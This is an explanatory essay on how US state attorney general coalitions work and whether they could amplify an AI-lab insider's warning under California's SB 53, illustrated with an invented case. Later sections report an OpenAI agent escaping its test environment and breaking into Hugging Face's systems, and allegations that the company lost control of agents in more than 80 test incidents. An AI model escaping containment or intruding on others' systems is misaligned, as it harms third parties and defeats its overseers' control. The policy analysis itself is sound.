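# State attorney general coalitions and insider warnings about AI companies

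## How state attorneys general act together, and what California's AI law allows

A state attorney general (AG) is the chief legal officer of a US state. The AG advises the state's agencies and legislature, represents the state in court, and can investigate and sue companies on the public's behalf. AGs often investigate and sue together, and their joint cases against tobacco companies, mortgage lenders and technology firms have led to some very large settlements. Since 2025 they have also acted against developers of artificial intelligence through joint letters, a joint investigation and lawsuits.

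In the same period, California gave its own AG a new role. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) protects certain AI employees who warn the AG about their employer. But it also limits what the AG can do with such a warning by capping civil penalties at $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company with billions in revenue. Whether the AGs of many states could overcome this limit by acting together on one insider's report depends first on how joint action works and what SB 53 permits, both of which people misunderstand fairly often.

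### What an attorney general can do

Voters elect the AG in 43 states, according to Wikipedia's *State attorney general*, and governors appoint most of the others. Including those of the territories, there are 56 AGs, and they share a national body, the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG). NAAG's *What Attorneys General Do* lists their duties, which include formal opinions for state agencies, criminal appeals, consumer protection, antitrust and civil suits on behalf of the state. NAAG explains that AGs represent the state and its residents and do not give legal advice to individuals. An employee who brings a warning to an AG therefore does not gain a lawyer and has no control over what the AG does next.

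AGs use mostly civil tools against companies. Only the AGs of Alaska, Delaware and Rhode Island can prosecute every kind of crime under their state's law, according to NAAG's *Powers and Duties*, while all AGs bring civil enforcement actions. They rely most on consumer protection laws, which are state statutes against unfair or deceptive business practices, usually with a penalty for each violation. Every state and the District of Columbia has authorized its AG to enforce such a statute, as Open Casebook's *Consumer Protection and State Attorneys General* notes, though coverage and remedies vary. The statutes tend to be worded generally enough that an AG can apply them to products that did not exist when legislators wrote the law.

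An AG investigates before filing any suit, and can legally demand documents or testimony by issuing an investigative subpoena (called a civil investigative demand in some states). Most private plaintiffs, unlike the AG, have to file a lawsuit before they can make a company hand over anything.

California's version of this power is broad. The state's Senate Judiciary Committee described it in *AB 2766 (Maienschein)* (2022), while considering whether to extend it to city and county lawyers. The AG can summon witnesses, demand documents, put written questions and administer oaths. A company that objects may refuse, and the AG must then ask a court to enforce the subpoena. The same statute lets the AG share evidence with a prosecutor in another state who is responsible for investigating the same unlawful activity, if the prosecutor agrees to keep it confidential. However, SB 53 has a separate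 rule on who may receive an employee's report. California's AG, Rob Bonta, supported the 2022 bill and wrote that investigations before filing had helped his office uncover misconduct, gauge its scale, share material with "sister state" partners and negotiate joint settlements.

An AG who has seen the evidence can drop the matter, settle or sue. Settlements range from informal agreements, the weakest kind, to consent judgments, the strongest. A court enters a consent judgment as its own order, so the court can punish the company for breaking it.

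### From a tip to a settlement

A multistate action is any letter, investigation, lawsuit or settlement in which several AGs work together. NAAG's *Multistate Litigation and Settlements* traces the practice to 1907, when AGs met in Missouri to discuss a common approach to Standard Oil. The modern consumer cases began with a case against General Motors in the late 1970s. By 2021, AGs were concluding about 25 to 35 multistate consumer settlements a year, according to NAAG's *Multistate Consumer Protection Actions*.

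Two or more states can choose to work together on a matter of common interest, and each can leave at any time, according to two attorneys general and their senior staff. *State AGs Highlight Changes to NAAG and Multistate Enforcement for 2023* (Singer, Stempson and Chun, 2022) reported their panel discussion.

**How a case starts.** Most multistate actions begin with staff lawyers rather than the elected AGs. Assistant AGs compare notes on weekly calls and at conferences until something prompts them to act. Reuters' *Navigating Multistate State AG Investigations* (2026), a guide for companies under investigation, lists whistleblower reports among the usual triggers, along with complaint trends and press stories. Other cases start when one state's AG investigates alone, finds that the conduct affected people across the country, and invites other AGs to join.

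Open Casebook's *Multistate Advocacy* includes a fictional teaching problem of this second sort. New Hampshire's two-person consumer division subpoenas a large retailer and gets an internal email in which a vice president hopes "to turn bytes into billions" by selling customers' data. The email is damaging, but the division also has many other files that nobody has time to read, and it faces an aggressive defense lawyer. Students have to decide whether to call other states, and which ones. An insider's report could leave an AG in a similar position, with one striking piece of evidence and most of the work still to do, though California's office has far more staff.

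Forty offices are too many to run a case by group discussion, so a few usually lead it. Jonathan Skrmetti, then Tennessee's chief deputy AG and later its AG, described the usual arrangement at a 2020 conference on health-care privacy that JD Supra covered. One or two lead states set the strategy and do most of the work. Another six to ten form an executive committee and take on separate portions of the case. The remaining states mostly strengthen the case by adding their own legal claims. Choosing the committee members can take several meetings.

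States coordinate this way because their attorneys general have limited staff. Most AG offices have between 50 and 200 lawyers, Skrmetti said, and those lawyers also handle criminal appeals, constitutional cases and the defense of state agencies. Only a small group in each office works on data privacy, probably the closest specialty to AI. Coordination takes so much effort that states screen cases carefully. By the time a multistate group turns to a company, he said, the states are already fairly sure they should be looking at it.

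**Confidentiality agreements.** Public-records laws differ widely, so a document that one state can withhold may be available to journalists in another. Companies therefore ask the lead and participating states for confidentiality agreements before documents are shared. The AGs' panel in 2022 named long negotiations over these agreements as one cause of delay. California's AG can share investigative evidence only with an office that promises to protect it.

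A joint letter is the mildest way for AGs to approach a company. One AG's office drafts it and others sign. According to the law firm Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General NAAG About Consumer Protection*, NAAG arranges the calls and collects the signatures, and a letter backed by a bipartisan group of 36 or more AGs can go out on NAAG's letterhead. In August 2025, for example, 44 AGs, led by those of Tennessee, Illinois, North Carolina and South Carolina, wrote to Meta, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies about chatbots and children. NAAG acknowledged in its announcement that the letter "does not propose specific enforcement actions."

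A joint letter has no legal force of its own. A company that ignores it breaks no law by doing so and doesn't have to produce documents or pay a fine. But the letter puts the company on notice, which makes it harder to plead ignorance later, and it can be a first step toward enforcement. Discussing AGs' letters that urged the federal Food and Drug Administration to restrict tobacco products, the law firm Troutman (2022) observed that such letters, if nobody acts on them, have traditionally led to direct enforcement against the industry, including investigative subpoenas. Sometimes a company gives way sooner. Facebook dropped its plan for a children's version of Instagram after AGs objected in a joint letter, according to NAAG's history of multistate cases, but federal officials were also pressing the company, so it is hard to say how much the letter contributed.

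A company that receives a subpoena has to respond to it or contest it. A coalition has no subpoena power of its own, so each state issues demands under its own law, and the coalition depends on its members to share what they receive. Staff then read the material and work out which laws the company may have broken. The company's lawyers respond in meetings and white papers, and both sides explore whether a settlement is possible.

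**The lawsuit.** If talks fail, the AGs can file a joint complaint or parallel suits. They file jointly in federal court mainly when they are enforcing a federal law, such as the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, which lets AGs sue there on behalf of their residents. Otherwise each state files under its own statute in its own courts, as states led by Connecticut did against the credit-rating agencies Standard & Poor's and Moody's after the 2008 financial crisis. Those suits ran for several years, and Open Casebook puts the combined settlements at more than $2 billion.

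State laws differ, but Skrmetti argued that they usually overlap enough on the core of the conduct under investigation for states to coordinate. That applies well to a data breach, where the same failure exposes residents of every state, but less clearly to misconduct inside an AI lab that no consumer saw.

**The settlement.** NAAG points out that if 40 AGs settle with a company, there are 40 settlement agreements. The terms may be the same, but each AG decides whether to sign. Kelley Drye's *Attorneys General Revisit the State of Multistates* (2022) recounts that James Tierney, a former AG of Maine, withdrew his state from multistate actions he disagreed with, and that other AGs have left to settle separately or to litigate. States can also settle separately but at the same time. In 2020, Connecticut and California announced settlements with the health insurer Anthem over a data breach on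 the same day, for $39.5 million and $8.69 million respectively.

According to Skrmetti, a few aggressive states in these coalitions insist on stronger terms, states with little at stake go along, and the "strictest states tend to get their way." Crowell's *State Attorney General Perspectives on Improving the Multistate Investigation Process* (2024) reports that AGs on a 2024 conference panel worried that executive committees sometimes divide settlement funds in ways that are unfair to the other states.

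NAAG runs meetings and training, and supports the working groups in which AGs' staff share information on topics such as privacy. It is not a party to any lawsuit or settlement and has no authority over whom the AGs investigate or how a case ends, so it is a mistake to use "NAAG" to mean a group of AGs acting together, as people often do. NAAG also administers grants from funds that past settlements created. Committees of AGs decide who receives the grants, which typically pay for document storage, travel and expert witnesses. Expert witnesses could matter a good deal in a case about the inside of an AI laboratory, because few AG offices are likely to have anyone on staff who can read a model's access logs and explain what they prove.

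California often leads filings by Democratic attorneys general. Gibson Dunn's *The Rise of the State Attorneys General* (2026) counted 70 such filings, about 86 percent of them multistate. California led or co-led 32, and New York was second with 21. Many of the filings challenged the Trump administration on matters such as tariffs, so they are better evidence that California can assemble allies than that it can sustain a long technical case against a company.

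### What SB 53 punishes

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Its two-sentence enforcement section depends on definitions elsewhere in the enacted text, the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025).

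A "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" also had, together with its affiliates, more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Smaller frontier developers still have duties under the Act, such as reporting serious incidents, but only large ones face the civil penalty.

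The central duty is to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework," a document describing how the company assesses and limits catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The framework must cover the company's internal use of its models as well as public releases.

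The company largely decides what its framework promises, and the state can then hold it to those promises. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written for legislators shortly before the final vote, called the bill "very light-touch" and noted that it sets no particular standards for these disclosures.

A large frontier developer is liable for a penalty if it does any of four things:

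- It fails to publish or transmit a document that the Act requires. Besides the framework, these include a transparency report for each new model and regular summaries, for California's Office of Emergency Services, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use.
- It makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about its compliance with its framework. Statements that were reasonable and in good faith are exempt.
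- It fails to report a critical safety incident, normally within 15 days of discovering it.
- It fails to comply with its own framework.

The penalty depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. The enacted text has no higher tier for repeat offenders, though some secondary summaries wrongly give a maximum of $10 million for repeat violations. That figure probably comes from an earlier version of the bill, since the Assembly committee listed a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million among the changes that sponsors had accepted to meet opposition. The codified section in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* and the 2026 copy in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code* both match the enacted text. The Act does not define "violation," so lawyers could argue over how many violations a given course of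 conduct contains.

The same narrowing removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030. To my mind's eye of an enforcer this may be the bigger loss.

Without auditors, an employee's warning is one of the few ways the attorney general could learn that a company is secretly violating its framework.

The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. Theft of a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. Pho (2026) reported in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not apply to a hacking episode involving OpenAI.

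Only California's AG can sue for the penalty; employees, district attorneys and other states' AGs cannot. The penalty section provides for money but not for a court order to stop the conduct. However, the Act expressly does not limit remedies under existing laws, such as California's Unfair Competition Law (UCL), a general statute against unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices.

The Act protects "covered employees," whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The company may not prevent them from telling the AG about a violation of the Act, or about a specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, and may not retaliate if they do. They need only reasonable cause to believe the information. Late amendments removed this protection for contractors. Employees in other roles have to rely on California's older whistleblower statute.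 Employees' reports to the AG are exempt from public-records requests, and from 2027 the AG must give the legislature and governor a yearly anonymized summary of the reports the office has reviewed.

These rules may change. Bonta and a state senator have introduced a bill to set "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026). New York and Illinois now also have frontier AI laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

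### An invented example

Suppose an employee of a California AI laboratory tells the state's AG that the chief executive has been secretly using an unreleased model, with its safeguards removed, for private ends. The company's published framework bars internal use of unreleased models until a risk review is complete and requires their safeguards to stay on. The employee has seen access logs and a few internal messages. The model took more than 10^26 operations to train, the company's revenue is well above $500 million, and the employee's job is to assess the risk of safety incidents. This fictional case deliberately favors the employee by making the company large enough for the penalty and giving the employee a job that the law covers.

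The natural charge is that the company failed to comply with its framework. The employee does not have to show that the chief executive came close to causing a catastrophe, because a breach of the company's own published rules is enough. But the charge depends on how specific those rules are. If they had vaguely called for "appropriate controls" on internal use, the same conduct might not have violated them.

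The AG could also accuse the company of misleading the public if it kept saying that it followed its framework. The company's lawyers would argue that whoever wrote the statement believed it, and the AG would answer that the chief executive knew it was false. The duty to send risk summaries to the Office of Emergency Services looks less promising, because it applies to assessments the company has made, and the secret use has probably never been assessed. There is also no obvious incident to report, since nobody has been hurt and a person switching off safeguards is different from a model deceiving its developer.

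So the AG has a credible witness, the power to demand the logs, and one fairly strong claim. If the court finds a single violation, it can impose a penalty of at most $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of the lowest annual revenue at which the penalty applies. The company would owe the penalty, and its chief executive would owe nothing under the Act.

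## The view that a coalition strengthens an insider's warning

AGs who lead multistate actions usually defend them on practical grounds. At a 2022 conference that Kelley Drye covered, Brian Frosh of Maryland called joint cases a "force multiplier" for offices with limited resources. Kwame Raoul of Illinois said that an AG can learn through them about problems he or she had not been watching. Most AGs would be in that position with respect to what happens inside an AI lab.

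Law professor Danielle Citron gives the fullest academic defense of this view in *The Privacy Policymaking of State Attorneys General* (2016). She obtained records from 42 states, interviewed AGs and their staff, and concluded that multistate investigations grow stronger as more states take part. The head of consumer protection in Illinois told her that AGs have more leverage over a company together than separately.

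Having more states involved might help for several reasons, and the invented case of the chief executive and the unreleased model fits some of them much better than others. All of these reasons assume that other states find out what the employee told California.

### Each state's own law

The cap applies only to penalties under SB 53. AGs in other states can sue under their own consumer protection laws, which carry separate penalties. Citron puts the Illinois penalty at $50,000 per unlawful act, so 20 such acts could cost a company $1 million, as much as the cap.

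AGs have already applied these general laws to AI companies. Texas used its statute against Pieces, which sold hospitals an AI tool for summarizing patients' information. The state's AG alleged that Pieces had overstated the tool's accuracy, and the two sides settled in 2024. Frazier (2025) takes the case as a sign that AGs can police AI without new and highly specific legislation, in *Amid Federal Push for AI Innovation, Who Will Look Out for Consumers?* One state's work can also save other states effort. Kentucky has sued the chatbot company Character Technologies over harm to minors. Two lawyers at the firm O'Melveny wrote in Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) that other states could adapt Kentucky's complaint to their own statutes.

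But the conduct has to break those statutes, and in the invented case it might not. The chief executive used the model privately and sold nothing. The obvious claim is deception, because the company kept telling the public that it followed its framework. Hospitals presumably care a great deal about the accuracy of a tool they are buying, but few chatbot subscribers will have read a lab's framework, and a judge might doubt that the false statement mattered to them. An AG could argue instead that the conduct was unfair, but Citron points out that some states ban only deceptive practices. Thirty states could therefore join the case with far fewer than thirty usable claims.

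### Staff, experts and outside lawyers

Small states often join cases they could not have run alone, and they help with tasks such as reviewing documents. Citron shows how offices can build expertise over a series of such cases. Vermont's office worked with a local university's computer science department and kept a professor on retainer. A multistate settlement with the retailer TJX funded privacy training for 44 lawyers from AG offices around the country.

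In April 2025, California Attorney General Bonta, six other state AGs and California's privacy agency signed a memorandum to share expertise and coordinate investigations. "Data knows no borders," Bonta said in a statement quoted in Maynard Nexsen's *Seven State AGs and CPPA Form Privacy Regulatory Consortium* (2025). The California Privacy Protection Agency's *State Regulators Form Bipartisan Consortium to Collaborate on Privacy Issues* (2025) gives the group's more cautious explanation, that the members can collaborate because their privacy laws share basic features. Few states have a frontier AI law, so a similar coalition on frontier AI would have less shared law to rely on.

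Sharing expertise also helps only if at least one office has it. Frazier favors enforcement by AGs but concedes that many of their offices lack the technical capacity to keep up with AI. If no office in a coalition has anyone who can read a model's access logs, the members could still split the cost of hiring an expert.

Private law firms could fill part of the gap. The firm representing Kentucky played a lead role in the opioid and social media litigation, so it has experience running very large cases. Vertinsky and Guttman (2021) argue that the incentives of AGs and private firms can divert a public health case from its public purpose. Something similar could happen here, because a firm that earns a share of the recovery would have good reason to look for customers with a claim to money, and the chief executive's secret access might become a side issue. States can avoid this by doing the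 work themselves. According to Open Casebook, they fought the credit-rating agencies without lawyers on contingency fees.

### When one office does nothing

If California's AG is busy with other cases or finds the employee unconvincing, the company no longer risks SB 53's penalty. A company that faces many AGs cannot count on all of them dropping the matter.

For example, Google's Street View cars collected data from unsecured wireless networks across the country, possibly including whole emails. The Federal Trade Commission declined to investigate, according to Citron, but Connecticut and seven other states formed an executive committee and pursued the company. Google settled with 38 states and the District of Columbia for $7 million. The sum was trivial for Google, and the terms on its future privacy practices were probably worth more.

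By then, though, everyone knew about Street View, and Connecticut didn't need a tip. In the invented case, only California has the employee's report. If its AG quietly drops the matter, the other AGs won't notice, because they never knew about the report. A coalition protects against one office's silence only if that office or the employee has already told the others.

### Support from both parties

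Bonta is a Democrat, and he has backed a bill to put "speed limits" on AI development. If he sued an AI company alone, the company could say that the lawsuit was part of a political campaign. That would be harder to argue if Tennessee or Utah had joined the suit.

*State Public-Law Litigation in an Age of Polarization*, a law review article that takes a largely favorable view of lawsuits by states, warns of a backlash from courts and politicians if such suits are, or seem to be, bitterly partisan. AGs can cross party lines more easily than most state officials. Derthick, a political scientist who studied the tobacco litigation, attributed the unity of very different states partly to the AGs' freedom to act independently of the rest of their governments. A Republican AG can join a case against a technology company even if the governor would rather stay out.

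Republican and Democratic attorneys general have already worked together on some AI matters. Two from each party led the August 2025 letter on chatbots and children. In November 2025, attorneys general from both parties formed an AI task force, and one of its leaders, Jeff Jackson of North Carolina, explained that "we can't wait" for Congress, as Law360's *2025's Most Notable State AG Activity By The Numbers* reports.

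When he introduced the 2025 letter, Skrmetti, a Republican, gave some reason to think that attorneys general would also unite over misconduct inside a lab. In the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025), he treated an algorithm that goes wrong as a fixable problem and objected much more strongly to executives who approve harmful conduct. The invented chief executive also approves harmful conduct, but the case involves no children, and child safety has drawn the largest coalitions so far.

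Older research does not settle which AGs would join a coalition. Provost (2006), in *The Politics of Consumer Protection*, examined multistate consumer settlements from 1989 to 1998 and found that the ideology of a state's voters helped to explain how often the state took part. He had expected liberal states to lead. Yet Whitford (2026), in *US states' scrutiny of OpenAI follows mounting concerns over Hugging Face hack*, reports that 15 Republican AGs and no Democrats wrote to OpenAI about a hacking incident in August 2026. So Republican AGs do care about what happens inside AI labs.

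### Investors, insurers and customers

An investigation can cost a company money long before any court imposes a penalty. OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing on June 8, 2026. That week, news broke that 42 AGs were investigating it, and New York's AG served it with a subpoena. OpenAI will have to disclose an investigation on this scale in its prospectus for investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026).

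An investigation could lower a company's valuation by far more than the cap. Investors had valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March, so a drop of a tenth of one percent would be a loss of $852 million. Nobody has shown that the 2026 investigation had any such effect, and investors may have treated it as one more lawsuit among dozens. But a company about to sell shares has a strong reason to resolve an investigation quickly.

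The investigation mainly concerned consumers, including the treatment of minors and health data. Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026) reports that New York's subpoena also covered deep learning models and internal company policies. An investigation into consumer harm can apparently lead an attorney general to request a lab's internal documents.

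Customers can respond to bad publicity too. In 2015 New York's AG and the Federal Communications Commission criticized PayPal's plan to make customers accept automated calls. Customers complained on social media, and PayPal gave in. The commission's enforcement chief told Citron that the company went further than the law required, to limit the damage to its reputation. The case supports the idea that publicity can change a company's behavior, but it is weaker evidence that publicity needs a coalition, because PayPal faced one state and one federal agency.

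The argument about insurers is mostly inference. An insurer that covers a company's directors against lawsuits would probably want to know that several AGs are asking about the chief executive, and it might raise the premium or exclude the matter from coverage.

In the invented case, publicity could expose the employee. Perhaps only a handful of people have seen the access logs. If the AGs announce that they are investigating the chief executive's use of an unreleased model, he may be able to guess who reported him. SB 53 forbids retaliation, but the employee would still have to prove it. The AGs could protect the employee better by making a vaguer announcement, but that would give investors less reason to worry.

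### Terms for the whole country

A company with one product and one set of engineers rarely wants to follow different rules in every state. If enough states agree on terms, the company will usually apply them everywhere. According to the National Association of Attorneys General, food companies changed their advertising nationwide after a series of cases in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Equifax reorganized its data security team after settling with 50 attorneys general over a breach.

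Companies sometimes want a coalition too. Provost notes that some defendants ask for all or most states to join a settlement, so that no other state can sue them later. According to Kelley Drye, Skrmetti said that without a coalition, separate opioid trials would have bankrupted the companies that distribute most of the country's medicines, and that people would have died as a result.

A settlement that changes a company's practices may be the most valuable thing a coalition could offer the employee, because SB 53's penalty is only monetary. In the Street View settlement, Google agreed to put an employee in charge of a privacy program, train its staff and write procedures for unauthorized data collection. An AI lab could agree to keep tamper-proof records of executives' access to its models, require two people to approve the removal of safeguards, and pay for a yearly outside review. The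 review would restore, for one company, something like the audits that legislators cut from SB 53. If the states insisted on a consent judgment, a court could enforce it.

Critics call this lawmaking by settlement because a few AGs and a company end up writing rules for the whole country. *State Public-Law Litigation in an Age of Polarization* argues that if states could not bring these suits, class action lawyers and interest groups, who are not accountable to voters, would still bring theirs.

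The company has to agree to any national terms. If California's claim is the only strong one, the company may prefer to pay up to $1 million and keep its internal affairs private. It will accept an outside reviewer only if it fears something worse, so the chance of national terms depends heavily on whether other states have laws that apply. Citron describes how one AG could also undermine the coalition by offering the company a weak deal, which would hurt the others' negotiating position. She also criticizes AGs for relying too much on informal agreements.

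### Publicity and legal force

A coalition can draw more attention to a warning without making it more enforceable. One example is the response to the July 2026 hacking incident, which SB 53 did not cover. During a security test, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face.

On August 3, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 colleagues wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company may have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. They asked it to stop the kind of test that had gone wrong and to preserve 11 categories of records, including any complaints or recommendations about safeguards in testing. They also demanded that no employee suffer for protected whistleblowing. Some of their information came from insiders through a news report, in which four people familiar with OpenAI's practices described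 staff struggling to keep up with the data from its tests.

Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, wanted "transparency and accountability of what really happened" (Iowa Attorney General, *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI*, 2026). But the coalition's letter did not require OpenAI to hand over any documents or cancel any tests. The closest it came to legal force was a warning that OpenAI could face sanctions for failing to preserve evidence if the matter went to court. A judge would impose those sanctions, regardless of how many attorneys general had signed the letter. The letter also gave employees no new protection, though it may have made managers more careful.

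Three weeks after the letter, one state that had signed it used its legal powers. The Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI on August 24 to find out whether the company had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act and other consumer laws.

In the invented case, California's AG would do better to serve a subpoena first, and to seek signatures for a public letter once the logs that prove the chief executive's access to the model are safe. If the letter came first, the chief executive would learn that the AGs knew about his access and could delete the logs. A court might then punish the company, but only after somebody had sued and shown that the logs once existed.

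## The view that coalitions are slow and poorly suited to the task

AGs would have to act quickly to secure the logs before sending a public letter, and critics of multistate actions doubt that a coalition can do this. They also doubt that AGs would choose such a case, that their staff could understand it, and that AGs should be the ones to settle it for the whole country.

### Delay and compromise

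A coalition takes time to agree on each step, and the lab may replace its best model several times while the lawyers negotiate. In the hypothetical case, the employee would spend those months working for the chief executive they had reported, and the settlement might govern access to a model that nobody uses anymore.

Margaret Lemos, a law professor, criticized these cases on other grounds in *Aggregate Litigation Goes Public* (2012). She compared suits that AGs bring for their residents with class actions, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of many people. In both, the interests of whoever controls the case may differ from those of the people it is meant to help. A judge must approve a class action settlement as fair, but AGs mostly avoid that check. The problem arises twice in a coalition, because each AG acts for a state's residents and a few lead AGs act for the other AGs.

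Hensler (2012), replying to Lemos in the *Harvard Law Review*, called Lemos's analysis careful but found it ironic that others had begun to attack AGs' suits as disguised class actions just when opponents of real class actions seemed to have won. The timing may explain why the criticism became popular, but it doesn't make Lemos wrong.

A better reply is that the few lead states can decide faster than forty could. But Elysa Dishman, another law professor, argues in *The Generals and the Company* that the other states free ride on the leaders' work, so a coalition of forty adds far less staff than its size suggests.

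Critics disagree about whether the settlements' terms are too weak or too strict. One would expect weak terms if every state has to accept them, but Skrmetti said that the strictest states usually get their way, and the political scientist Paul Nolette, a leading critic of these settlements, complains that they only ever add to regulation. Both complaints could be partly right if coalitions win many promises on matters that every state cares about and very little on anything else. They would probably win little on executives' access to unreleased models.

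The response to the Hugging Face hack of July 2026 offers some early evidence on speed. California's attorney general served a subpoena on September 30, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He sued OpenAI only 47 days later, on November 16, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). But eight states that coordinated their lawsuits had already sued on October 14. They avoided much of the usual bargaining by filing separately. Their cases were also mainly about children, so they may have started work long before the hack.

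The objection that coalitions are slow is the easiest to test, because subpoenas, complaints and settlements all have dates. It is harder to tell whether a settlement was weak, since nobody knows what the company would have conceded to a smaller or more determined group.

### Cases that voters can picture

Most AGs have to win elections, and many hope to win a higher office later. Dishman's *Enforcement Piggybacking* explains how this can distort their choice of cases by drawing them to those that promise a quick settlement and "splashy headlines." If several enforcers go after the same famous company, they have fewer staff left for less visible wrongdoing.

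A secret breach inside an AI lab is hard to explain to voters. The breach in the invented case could cause harm but hasn't hurt anyone. Any parent can picture a chatbot that encourages a teenager to commit suicide. An AG who plans to run for governor and has three lawyers to spare would probably assign them to the chatbot case.

Industry money could also make coalitions less suited to the task. Dishman thinks AGs are less likely than federal agencies to come under the influence of the companies they police, but notes that lobbyists have become more interested in AGs as their power has grown. Savit's *The New Front in the Clean Air Wars* examines how fossil-fuel companies have influenced AGs, and AI companies could try to do the same.

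The best counterexample is the Republican AGs' letter to OpenAI about the Hugging Face hack, which had nothing to do with children. Even so, when Dave Sunday of Pennsylvania announced that he had signed it, he spoke "as both Attorney General and a parent" (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

The October lawsuits cover both subjects. Bernard and Hendrix (2026) report in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the states mainly accuse the company of making false claims about safety, especially to parents, but also raise the hacking, and that Iowa added a separate count about tests of autonomous agents. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘OpenAI is hurting kids’* that the states also want to bar OpenAI from developing models that can improve themselves unless it can give certain assurances about them.

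A coalition could therefore add an employee's warning to its claims about children. That is better than nothing, but the AGs might well drop it in a settlement in exchange for stronger protections for teenagers.

The hack is a fairly easy test of whether AGs neglect technical risks, because it had a victim and was already in the news when they wrote their letter. A better test would be whether a coalition pursues misconduct inside a lab before the public has heard of it and before anyone has been harmed.

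### Judging a claim about a frontier model

AGs are generalists, as Dishman notes, and adding more generalists to a case does not produce a specialist.

The lack of expertise would matter as soon as the office had to decide whether to pursue the employee's report. The logs might prove that the chief executive used the model with its safeguards off, but developers often remove safeguards for legitimate reasons. For example, they cannot test whether a model is able to carry out a cyberattack if it refuses to attempt one. The company's engineers may say that the chief executive was running a test, and somebody in the AG's office has to know which records would prove them wrong.

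Pennsylvania's announcement is a small example of what can go wrong. The office wrote that OpenAI had "released" an experimental model in July, when the model's agents had actually escaped from a research environment meant to contain them. A press officer may have chosen the wrong word, but the difference between releasing a model and failing to contain it would be very important in court.

Defenders can answer that AGs have handled difficult industries before, even though few of the lawyers involved probably started out as experts on mortgage securities or drug trials. Multistate cases had produced $106 billion in penalties by 2019, according to figures from Philip Mattera and Anthony Kay Baggaley that Open Casebook reproduces. Banks and other financial companies accounted for $70 billion of this in 122 settlements, and drug companies for $10.4 billion in 137.

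AGs can also hire private lawyers. Gilles and Friedman (2012), in *After Class*, favor this for complex cases, although they acknowledge the political risks of paying those lawyers a share of the winnings. The eight states that sued in October have the same counsel, and large parts of their complaints are identical. But a firm paid from the winnings would have little reason to spend weeks checking an employee's tip about a violation of SB 53.

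California appears to have brought its case without an outside firm. The front page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists eight of the office's own lawyers besides Bonta. They make the technical argument that the attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. They also allege that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI missed or ignored signs that its agents had escaped.

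Other parts of the case require less technical knowledge. According to Xinhua, California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had disclosed only 27 to the public. Consumer protection lawyers routinely compare public statements with internal records. They would need an expert if OpenAI disputed what counts as losing control.

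The objection is partly right, and how much it matters depends on the charge. In the hypothetical case, an ordinary lawyer could compare the company's published rules with the access logs. But an expert would have to show how dangerous the secret use was, and the penalty under SB 53 depends on the severity of the violation. Once OpenAI's own experts respond, California's lawsuit should provide some evidence of how well an AG's office can handle such technical questions.

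### National policy without a legislature

Nolette's objection would apply even to a fast and competent coalition. He developed it in his book *Federalism on Trial* (2015) and summarized it in an essay for Law & Liberty. In *Commandeering Federalism*, Nolette (2016) describes how AGs threaten to sue a company on a legal theory that no court has tested. To avoid up to fifty lawsuits, the company pays and accepts a new code of conduct, which may contain duties that no legislature passed.

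AG settlements sometimes impose policies that a legislature has rejected. Congress repeatedly considered letting the Food and Drug Administration require advance approval of drug advertisements, but declined, partly out of concern for free speech. AGs then wrote such a requirement into a series of settlements with drug companies. According to Nolette, the $25 billion mortgage settlement of 2012 also created housing policies that Congress had turned down. AGs and companies negotiate these terms in private, so people who might object have little chance to do so.

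A state that disagrees with a settlement can't do much about it. Once the company agrees, its new duties are the same whether 10 states sign or 50, and an AG who refuses gives up the money. Nolette names only two AGs who hesitated over major settlements. William Pryor of Alabama resisted the tobacco settlement but eventually signed, and Scott Pruitt of Oklahoma held out against the mortgage settlement.

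This objection applies directly to the yearly outside review that a coalition might demand of a lab, since California's legislators chose to leave audits out of SB 53. Some of the AGs in the coalition would answer to voters in Iowa or Alabama, who have little to lose if a San Francisco company becomes less competitive. Dishman describes the general problem that a state can impose large penalties on a company based elsewhere and lose little itself, even if the penalties harm the rest of the country.

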